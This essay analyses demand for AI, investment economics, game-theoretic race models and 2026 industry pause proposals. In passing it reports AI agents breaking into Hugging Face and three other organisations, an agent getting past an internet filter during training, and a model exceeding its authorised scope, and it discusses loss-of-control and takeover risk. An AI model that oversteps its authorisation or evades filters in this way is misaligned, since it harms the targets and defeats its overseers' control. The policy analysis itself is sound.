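Pew found that 49 per cent of Americans used chatbots, even though most said AI was advancing too quickly. About a quarter used chatbots daily. The overall figure in 2024 was 33 per cent, although Pew worded the question differently that year. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the public still use AI every week.

The two sets of answers are consistent because they concern different things. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42 per cent of adults used chatbots to look things up, 20 per cent for medical advice, and 38 per cent of employed people for tasks at work. Existing systems can do all of this, so a person can want them and still dread more advanced ones. People also judge AI differently as users and as citizens. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll of 2,545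 adults on 9–13 October 2026 in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society, yet 50 per cent called it good for them personally.

*Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, describes a woman in Missouri who used AI services to help her through a legal dispute over housing that she could hardly have managed alone. She had also been fooled by AI-generated videos, and she doesn't want her two children to use AI in place of real contact with people. She is a customer for the legal help, and if she also helps fund the rest of her provider's work, she does so reluctantly.

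The opposition might weaken as people become familiar with AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026), 54 per cent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the United States, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users, though this may also be because optimists are more willing to use it. At work, opinion seems to be getting worse. Truthdig cites a survey by the jobs site Glassdoor in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81 per cent in 2019 to 43 per cent. Many of them use AI because an employer has told them to.

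For some services, people might prefer less AI even if more would be better. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI tool had proved more accurate. If patients insist on this and hospitals listen, better software won't remove the reason to employ radiologists. But patients are in a strong position to insist because the scans are of their own bodies, while few customers ask who processed their invoices.

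### Firms and investors

Firms want AI to lower costs and speed up work. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures discussed in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*. Big companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 per cent. These unaudited survey answers from managers suggest that many firms are buying AI for savings that they expect but can't yet see in their accounts.

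The companies selling AI have done better. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than 20 billion dollars in 2025, according to its chief financial officer (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), and was approaching 70 billion by September 2026, according to unnamed sources (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's had passed 65 billion by August 2026, according to a single source (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). All three figures are unaudited, and they project recent sales over a full year. An annualised 70 billion dollars means that OpenAI is selling about 5.8 billion dollars' worth a month, and it could sell less next month.

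Even if the true figures are well below these, people and firms are paying for more AI than some critics expected. The American Prospect's *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (September 2025) argued that too few people and businesses were subscribing for Silicon Valley to recoup its investment. Subscriptions have grown a great deal since, but so has the investment. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, March 2026) put planned spending on AI infrastructure by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. After the first-quarter results, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put all their planned capital spending for the year at about $725 billion, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Both figures are for planned spending, which companies can change and auditors don't check.

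Investors want a return, and a rough calculation shows how much AI use that requires. If the chips and buildings last five years, the four companies need $145 billion a year to recover one year's investment of $725 billion, before they pay for electricity or make any profit. They could get it by collecting $14,500 a year for each of 10 million jobs that AI did or sped up. If they kept investing at the same pace for five years, they would have to recover $725 billion a year, which would take 50 million jobs at the same fee.

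None of this requires superhuman AI, since a machine can do a job worse than a person and still save an employer money. But the more the companies spend, the more human work their systems have to take over to repay it. For example, investors who funded a writing assistant can end up needing it to replace writers to recoup their money.

Investment also gives a few wealthy people a larger say than they would have in an opinion poll. The American Prospect cites a Quinnipiac poll in which households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do them more good than harm by three to one, while households earning less than $50,000 expected the reverse by two to one. Polls weight these households equally, but capital markets give far more weight to the richer ones, which are more optimistic about AI.

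### Developers and their staff

Only developers and some governments explicitly ask for superhuman AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Profit explains part of this and competition among developers explains more, but some developers also want things that money can't yet buy. Truthdig quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on superintelligence giving people "radical capabilities", such as greater intelligence or a modified biology, and describes OpenAI's Sam Altman as arguing that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. The piece is hostile, and it infers from such remarks that both men are pursuing a digital afterlife, which the remarks don't establish. A reader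 commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the game theory of the race, raises a more ordinary motive. Getting superintelligence soon, the reader says, could determine whether a person dies of old age or lives more or less indefinitely. The essay's author replies that heads of AI companies may well take this into account, even if most government decision-makers don't.

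Whether these hopes require superhuman AI is disputed. The actor Stephen Fry, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, says people can get the most from AI with "simply no need" for superintelligence. He is probably right about much of what the public wants. Bryson Gillette asked its respondents about a weaker, "expert-level" AI that performs as well as skilled human experts, and 83 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it. Only 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But nobody knows how much progress expert-level systems would make against ageing, so a 70-year-old who hopes to be saved has a reason to want superhuman AI without waiting to find out.

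The public has a more negative view of the companies. In a CBS News poll of 2,064 Americans in May 2026, large majorities thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler.

The views of staff are harder to judge. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52 per cent of people working in AI supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group, compared with 39 per cent of technology workers generally. The survey can't have included many AI workers, so the margin of error is wide, and very few people who work in AI work on the most advanced models. Still, if the figure is roughly right, nearly half of AI workers don't support unrestricted development, though companies can continue without their support as long as enough engineers keep working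 for them.

### Armed forces and governments

Governments buy AI that already exists. According to Birnbaum, there were reports by March 2026 that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in military operations in Venezuela and Iran. Choosing targets or sifting intelligence takes speed and reliability, and an army can gain a lot from systems that are far from superhuman. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, a slight majority of Americans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36 per cent supported it.

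The White House also wants more advanced AI. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted in Czech by iDNES.cz, said President Trump was determined to keep America leading the world in superintelligence while protecting its consumers. Governments hope such a lead will give them security against rivals, which might require superhuman AI if a rival could get it first.

This is a lower priority for American voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China. A science teacher from Utah told the reporters that she couldn't see why one country had to do something just because another did.

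The European Union's policy has the same conflict between wanting everyone to slow down and wanting more computers of its own. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has shown she is open to calls for limits on AI development, Magyar Nemzet reports, while the EU spends billions on supercomputers to catch up with the United States and China.

### How superhuman AI could be built though few ask for it

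Most buyers want something less than superhuman AI, but a few powerful actors want superhuman AI itself. Those actors might build it deliberately with money from the other buyers. It could also result from a series of purchases that each make sense for the buyer.

The employer's 8-dollar machine costs 18 dollars once a person has spent 15 minutes checking its work. If a new version makes fewer mistakes and needs only 3 minutes of checking, the total falls to 10 dollars at the same rental price, so the employer would gladly pay a few dollars more for it. Later versions also plan the work, then supervise the other machines, then improve the software they all run on. At each step the employer compares the new version with the last one, without ever deciding whether to have superhuman AI.

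The small risks from each new version add up. Suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. A buyer may find that tolerable, but over 20 versions the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Many people who would accept each version's risk would refuse an 18 per cent risk if offered all 20 versions at once.

Much of the harm also falls on people who aren't party to the sale. An upgrade might be worth 1 million dollars to the firm that buys it and do 3 million dollars' worth of harm, spread evenly over a million people. Each of them loses 3 dollars, which is too little to sue over. The firm's owner, as one of the million, also loses only 3 dollars, so the firm buys the upgrade even though it does more harm than good. If a thousand firms each do the same, every one of the million people loses 3,000 dollars, and only the thousand owners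 come out ahead. The client with the AI lawyer is in the same position as these owners, saving money while other people bear most of the harm.

Customers also can't choose what their money funds. A subscription to a chatbot that drafts letters helps pay for the developer's research into the next model, and there is no cheaper version that excludes the research. It wouldn't matter much if most people refused to subscribe. At 20 dollars a month, before running costs, a developer could match Alibaba's 53 billion dollars in a single year with about 220 million subscribers, less than 3 per cent of the world's population.

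A weak point in the argument from small steps is its assumption that the path to superhuman AI consists of products people want for their own sake. If the last stage needed an enormous training run that improved nothing customers cared about, somebody would have to pay for it deliberately, and others could see it coming and object. Aguirre's proposal to draw a line at systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable at once relies on steps being visible in this way. On the evidence so far, the useful steps and the dangerous ones overlap a good deal; for example, an agent that can write software for a bank can also write it for an AI laboratory.

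Most of the public seem to expect superhuman AI to be developed whether or not they want it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64 per cent of respondents wanted it to be developed only once it was safe, or never, but 67 per cent thought that someone would develop it, and 23 per cent thought that the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. People who hold both views have little reason to give up a useful product, since they expect that doing so would change nothing.

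### If consumers lost interest

A slump in ordinary demand would still slow developers down. For example, a developer might spend 100 billion dollars a year, with 50 billion coming from customers, 40 billion from investors and 10 billion from government contracts. If half the customers left, sales would fall to 25 billion. Investors would magnify the fall, because they pay today for sales they expect in later years, and they might now put in only 10 billion. With the government's 10 billion, the developer would have 45 billion left, and it would postpone its next model or train a smaller one.

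The government's 10 billion comes from taxes, so it doesn't depend on consumer demand. A defence ministry buys AI because of what its rivals might do, and that doesn't change when chatbot subscriptions fall. The slump might even help the government, because unused data centres would be cheap to rent and engineers would be looking for work. But the government would have to find another 55 billion dollars a year to restore the developer's old budget. A large state could afford that if it considered the project vital, but most smaller ones could not. A collapse in consumer demand would therefore reduce the number of actors able to fund advanced AI, but not to zero.

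### What could shrink demand

Disappointing returns would reduce demand most directly. McKinsey's unchanged 37 per cent hints at disappointment, and in the October poll that The Pulse of NH reports, only 20 per cent of Americans saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, while 38 per cent saw little or none. Users are happier. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of all adults, or about three-fifths of those who use chatbots, thought that chatbots helped their own productivity. Buyers who were losing faith would cancel, but reported revenue has risen.

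Incidents have so far changed opinions more than purchases. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. The reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearing 70 billion dollars came two months after the attack. Alarm about extinction may have had a larger effect on individuals. In September, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, almost one in four Britons told Opinium that such warnings had led them to use AI less or stop. Among those aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. According to LBC, the vast majority of them had cut down rather than stopped, and people tend to overstate their own restraint.

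Liability would raise the price of the upgrade. If the law made the seller pay for the 3 million dollars of harm, the seller would have to charge at least that much, and a firm that gains 1 million would refuse to buy. This would work for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for. It would do less about a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns and there may be no court left to hear the case. As of late 2026, there is little evidence that liability is having this effect. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, but an investigation alone does not make companies pay for harm.

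Truthdig urges its readers to boycott AI. Boycotts are difficult because each person who joins gives up something useful and gets almost nothing back. Refusing to host a data centre is easier, since residents avoid the noise and the strain on water and electricity without losing their chatbots. Local opposition grew in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, and 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in the spring. New York and Texas paused permits for large ones. Such refusals restrict the supply of compute to every developer that wants to build there, whoever its customers are.

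However, they may have little to do with superintelligence. Over the same months, Annenberg found no change in what Americans expected of AI as a whole, and the people Quinnipiac polled in March mostly cited electricity costs, water use and noise as their reasons. A developer with a quiet site, its own power station and a willing county could address most of those objections and still train the same model.

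## Why companies build what they would prefer nobody built

A developer with a site, a power supply and willing investors still has to choose to build, and some heads of AI companies say they would rather go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men, along with Amodei's reservation that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Both companies went on developing stronger models.

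The two men may have meant what they said, since a firm that expects to lose from a race can still expect to lose more by staying out.

### Ten firms and one prize

In an example with invented numbers, ten firms could each try to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 1, and all firms that race have the same chance of being first. If there is a catastrophe, nobody gets the prize and every firm loses 5, including any that stayed out of the race. The risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if one firm races, and each further firm adds 1 percentage point because a more crowded race leaves less time for safety.

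If *n* firms race and the risk is *r*, each racer expects a payoff of (1 − *r*)/*n* − 5*r*, and each firm outside the race expects −5*r*.

| Firms racing | Risk of catastrophe | Each racer expects | Each firm outside expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.34 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 5% | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 11% | −0.46 | (no firm outside) |

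When nine firms are racing, the tenth expects a payoff of −0.50 if it stays out and −0.46 if it enters, so it enters. The other nine are in the same position, so all ten race and each expects to lose 0.46, although each would have had 0 if none had raced.

Universal abstention is not stable by itself either. If no other firm is racing, a firm that starts can expect a payoff of 0.88, compared with 0 if it abstains.

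The danger doesn't deter the tenth firm because the firm faces most of it either way. The 10 per cent risk from the other nine gives it an expected loss of 0.50 whether it enters or not. Entering adds one percentage point of risk, which raises the expected loss by only 0.05, and brings a one-in-ten chance at the prize, worth 0.089. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when rivals choose to deploy AGI. In its model, the loss from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out entirely, so even an enormous catastrophe has no deterrent effect.

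In the ten-firm example, the loss from a catastrophe only partly cancels out of a firm's decision, and the result depends on how much risk one more firm adds. The tenth firm would stay out if its entry raised the risk by more than about 1.8 percentage points, or if its loss from a catastrophe were more than 8.9 times the prize. If that loss were 50 times the prize, no firm would enter however many others were racing, and even a lone racer would expect a small net loss (0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02). An executive who expects to die in the catastrophe might well rate the loss that high. But if later entrants added almost no risk, a firm that expected the others to race would still join them, even if its loss would be that large. Fear of the technology can therefore stop a firm from wanting to build it, provided the firm believes that its own decision affects the danger.

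### Speed, safety and the number of firms

The example takes the risk as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) derive it from how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

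Their main result is that the expected value to firms of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the market exceeds a critical size, yet the firms race anyway. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that the tenth firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

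The condition for the critical size is stricter than it may sound. In the table, a racer's expected value turns negative when the fourth firm enters, but this is mostly because the racer will probably lose. Getting there first would still be worth 0.89 − 0.55 = 0.34 in a field of ten. If the field could grow, the value of getting there first would turn negative with the sixteenth firm, when the risk reaches 17 per cent and the winner can expect 0.83 − 0.85 = −0.02. The sixteenth firm would still enter, because its share of the prize (0.83/16 ≈ 0.052) is slightly more than the 0.05 it loses by entering. At that size, every firm is racing to build something it would prefer nobody built, in order to stop another firm from building it first.

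Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use the model to compare policies. Consolidation into fewer, larger firms shifts resources from speed to safety. In the ten-firm example, mergers that left three firms would cut the risk from 11 to 4 per cent and raise each firm's expected payoff from −0.46 to 0.12. Each of the three would then prefer the race to nobody building, and a single remaining firm would have the most to gain. Consolidation therefore lowers the risk and leaves fewer firms for a government to restrain, but it also increases each firm's demand for AGI.

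In the model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then work on safety as well as capability. A cap on computing power would therefore delay AGI in any market, but in a market of two or three firms it might also make AGI more dangerous.

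When a firm makes a binding commitment to spend more on safety and move more slowly, and its rivals believe it, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could influence private firms in a similar way, but it would also be one more project trying to build AGI.

A promise to share the prize affects the motive to race more directly. If all ten firms in the example agreed to split the prize equally, whoever won it, a firm that raced alone would expect 0.098 − 0.10 = −0.002, which is just enough of a loss to keep every firm from racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models pledges to share very large profits and concludes that firms would often want to join, and would not want to back out once they learned more about their competitors' strength. A firm that had already won might be harder to hold to its pledge, particularly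 if the prize was superhuman AI.

### Is a crowd worse than a pair?

One of the three economists had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about numbers. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its system, and looser systems are both stronger and more dangerous. Firm *i* expects

*U*ᵢ = [1 − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)] · *π*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ^*α* / Σ*x*ⱼ^*α* − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)

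where *x*ᵢ is the looseness of its own restrictions, *x*ₘₐₓ is that of the loosest firm, and *F* is the probability of catastrophe. The prize *π*ᵢ is measured against a catastrophe that costs 1, and *α* expresses how decisively the stronger system wins.

The risk of catastrophe depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions. A stricter firm gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match. All firms end up equally loose, and whether a given level of looseness can last depends only on the firm that most wants to win. All firms being reckless is always a possible equilibrium, and it is the only one if a small technical lead is decisive enough, even when every firm values winning at a tiny fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

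For firms to settle at some level short of full recklessness, loosening by a further 1 per cent must reduce the chance of survival by at least

*α* · (*N* − 1)/*N*² · *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*) per cent

where *N* is the number of firms and *π* is the prize for the keenest one. With *π* at 0.2 (a catastrophe five times as large as the prize, as in the ten-firm example) and *α* at 1, this comes to 0.045 per cent for two firms and 0.018 per cent for ten. Ten firms can therefore settle at a point where two would still be loosening. In a large field a slightly stronger system rarely changes who wins, so there is less to gain from taking the extra risk.

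The two models give different results because an additional firm has a different effect in each. In the earlier model, it adds danger only if it is less careful than every other firm, while in the later one it makes all firms hurry. Real AI development probably has some of both. A single company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the pressure to train and release quickly affects the whole industry. Both models imply that a developer would be more careful without a rival.

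Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that rivals may deploy too early in order to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait so that another firm takes the risk of deploying first. Their paper is about when firms deploy, though, and a company can keep developing AI while it waits for a rival to go first.

### If each could see the other stop

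A race lasts for years, and firms can respond to one another along the way. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits and takes customers from its rival, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Once both stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

Each firm prefers to keep building regardless of what the other does while the risk is low, but once the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if the other stops. The two firms can therefore move from something like a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the technology becomes more dangerous, without any change in their values. This may be why Hassabis and Amodei could sincerely favour a joint pause in 2026 even if they would have rejected one some years earlier.

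If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples it goes no further than

*T* = (1/*κ*) · ln[(*β* + *γ*/2)/*λ*₀]

Here *β* is the rate at which progress raises a firm's own earnings, *γ* is how strongly a lead shifts customers, *λ*₀ is the initial risk of disaster and *κ* is how fast that risk grows. With *β* at 0.3, *γ* at 1, *λ*₀ at 0.2 and *κ* at 0.4, a firm level with its rival gains at a rate of 0.8 by continuing. The risk reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units of progress, and beyond that point continuing isn't worth it. A firm whose only rival had made no progress would stop at about 1.9, so competition can carry the technology nearly twice as far, though not indefinitely.

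The result changes if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind, and stays exposed to disaster, until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is quick and some further conditions hold, both firms stop, although each waits a little in the hope that the other will go first. The result also depends on trust. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, such as the executive Carlsmith describes who considers the danger imaginary, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster.

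These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that demand will fade as the danger grows, but they assume that stopping is irreversible, which doesn't fit AI companies well. In the model, a firm that sees its rival stop knows that the race with that rival is over, but a real company that suspends a training run can restart it within weeks, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

### The pledge, the letter and the essay

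The year's first big decision was the opposite. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The tenth firm reasons the same way, because a firm that pauses without a lead gives up its chance of winning and leaves most of the danger in place. The change also shows why rivals might discount such pledges. Anthropic could withdraw this one on its own, so it was a weak commitment device in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' sense.

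By June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was calling for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily halt frontier development together. In late July, employees across the industry released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 people at frontier AI companies had signed as of one count. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

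The open letter's signatories asked for preparation for later coordination, with no change to the current pace, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, and nobody halted anything as a result.

Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says this objection has some merit. It is weak against a single company, because in the ten-firm example no firm improves its own position by leaving, though all would welcome a rule that made every firm leave. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The objection is stronger against the companies as a group, since they could try to agree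 among themselves to stop.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a coordinated slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises its three steps: give outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinate among frontier companies in democratic countries, then coordinate with other governments, including authoritarian ones. In 2023 Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense. He now argued that current systems provided far more evidence of how AI fails, and that an extra year or two before "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

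His rivals mostly agreed with the principle. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. But in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model as an example of a company acting alone.

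The companies adopted the step that burdens them least. An evaluator who works on-site with access to a company's systems doesn't slow a training run unless someone acts on the findings. Coordinating on pace would demand more of them, and Amodei wanted waivers for it from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an agreement among competitors as collusion. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports Altman's reply that companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, though he was speaking of shared safety standards, not a common limit on pace. The same article mentions that David Sacks and other commentators questioned Amodei's motives. A company near the front gains if everyone holds position, and so does one that sincerely fears the race, so a company's support for a collective slowdown doesn't show which of the two it is.

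### The pauses

Between July and September companies did stop some of their own work.

| Company | What it halted | For how long | What came before | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | OpenAI held back some training in the same season |
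| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards | An agent's escape from internet restrictions | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |

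Altman said that the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered only the reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) meant to prepare models for deployment. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

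Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its AI models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. So two leading rivals were holding back some work that summer. Each was responding to its own accidents, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's, so this resembles the mutual slowing in the theoretical models only a little.

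The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

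These decisions are hard to explain if competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep training and to release its model on time. Its rivals were launching products, and no law forced it to stop. The September pause is the best evidence of restraint because OpenAI tied its end to safeguards rather than a date. If the pause lasted while competitors overtook the company, it would be hard to explain as the behavior of a company simply trying to win a race.

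However, a racing firm would choose short pauses anyway. Suppose that a few weeks' delay lowers one firm's chance of winning from 10 to 9.5 per cent in the ten-firm example. The delay lowers the firm's expected payoff by about 0.0045, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by even 0.09 of a percentage point. Staying out for good lowers the payoff by twenty times as much and would have to cut the risk by about 1.8 points. Incidents also create costs that rivals don't share, such as lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. These costs don't cancel out as a common catastrophe does, so an incident can stop a company even if the prospect of extinction did not.

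This explanation accounts for the summer pauses better than a loss of demand does. The pauses followed break-ins and covered parts of the companies' work. OpenAI's lasted two weeks, which is 2 to 4 per cent of the one or two years that Amodei thinks would make a substantial difference. The releases by rivals are weaker evidence, because a model released in September may have finished training long before. Still, no competitor announced a pause in response to OpenAI's.

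An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and resume paused work only after meeting safety thresholds. One version relies on public pressure alone. In another, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. Under that arrangement, the test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might also have stopped work at Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI would have lost little ground to them by reporting the results.

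OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the release. A company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, and Aguirre's account of a takeover begins with such research, in which AI systems help design their successors.

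## When a state gains by not building

A government can stop every company on its territory at once, but it can't stop companies in another country. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that an agreement between the United States and China to show restraint would therefore probably not last. His essay *the free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, begins with the military value of being first. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition whose technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's routed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

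Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines. If AI systems improve one another very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

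He concludes that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable if the race were close. Breakout, a secret or sudden resumption of development by a party to the agreement, would be too easy and too tempting. In his view, governments that took the danger seriously enough to want a treaty would by then also have realised that falling months behind could leave them behind for good, which would give them a reason to break it.

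A state has two motives for breakout here, the hope of winning and the fear that its rival will break out first. A high enough risk of losing control of the AI removes only the hope of winning.

### The risk at which stopping pays

Suppose that two states can each build superhuman AI or abstain. If neither builds, nothing changes and each scores 0. A state that builds alone loses control of its AI with probability *q*. If it keeps control, it gains a prize *W*, and if it loses control, every state suffers a loss *D*. Building alone is therefore worth

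(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

Abstaining is worth 0 as long as the rival abstains too, so it is the better choice when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this rule to argue that a treaty is more feasible than people assume. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is *W*/(10*W*), or 10 per cent. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who held that a treaty can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. By this rule, he would be right only about a state that would lose no more from the catastrophe than it would gain by winning. One reader of the essay thinks a state could be in that position, since the winner might get to shape the whole future according to its own values, but doubts that real decision-makers think that way.

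The rule also weakens one part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If a government comes to believe that superintelligence is twice as powerful as it had thought, it may double its estimates of both *W* and *D*. The threshold then stays where it was, so the government's decision changes only if it also revises its estimate of *q*.

To see what happens when the rival builds, suppose that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that two racing states have equal chances. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, each state can expect the following:

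| Chance of losing control | Both abstain | Build alone | Both build | Abstain while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 20 per cent. In the stag hunt, a state that built alone would make itself worse off, but it would still build if it expected its rival to, because building would at least give it a chance of winning.

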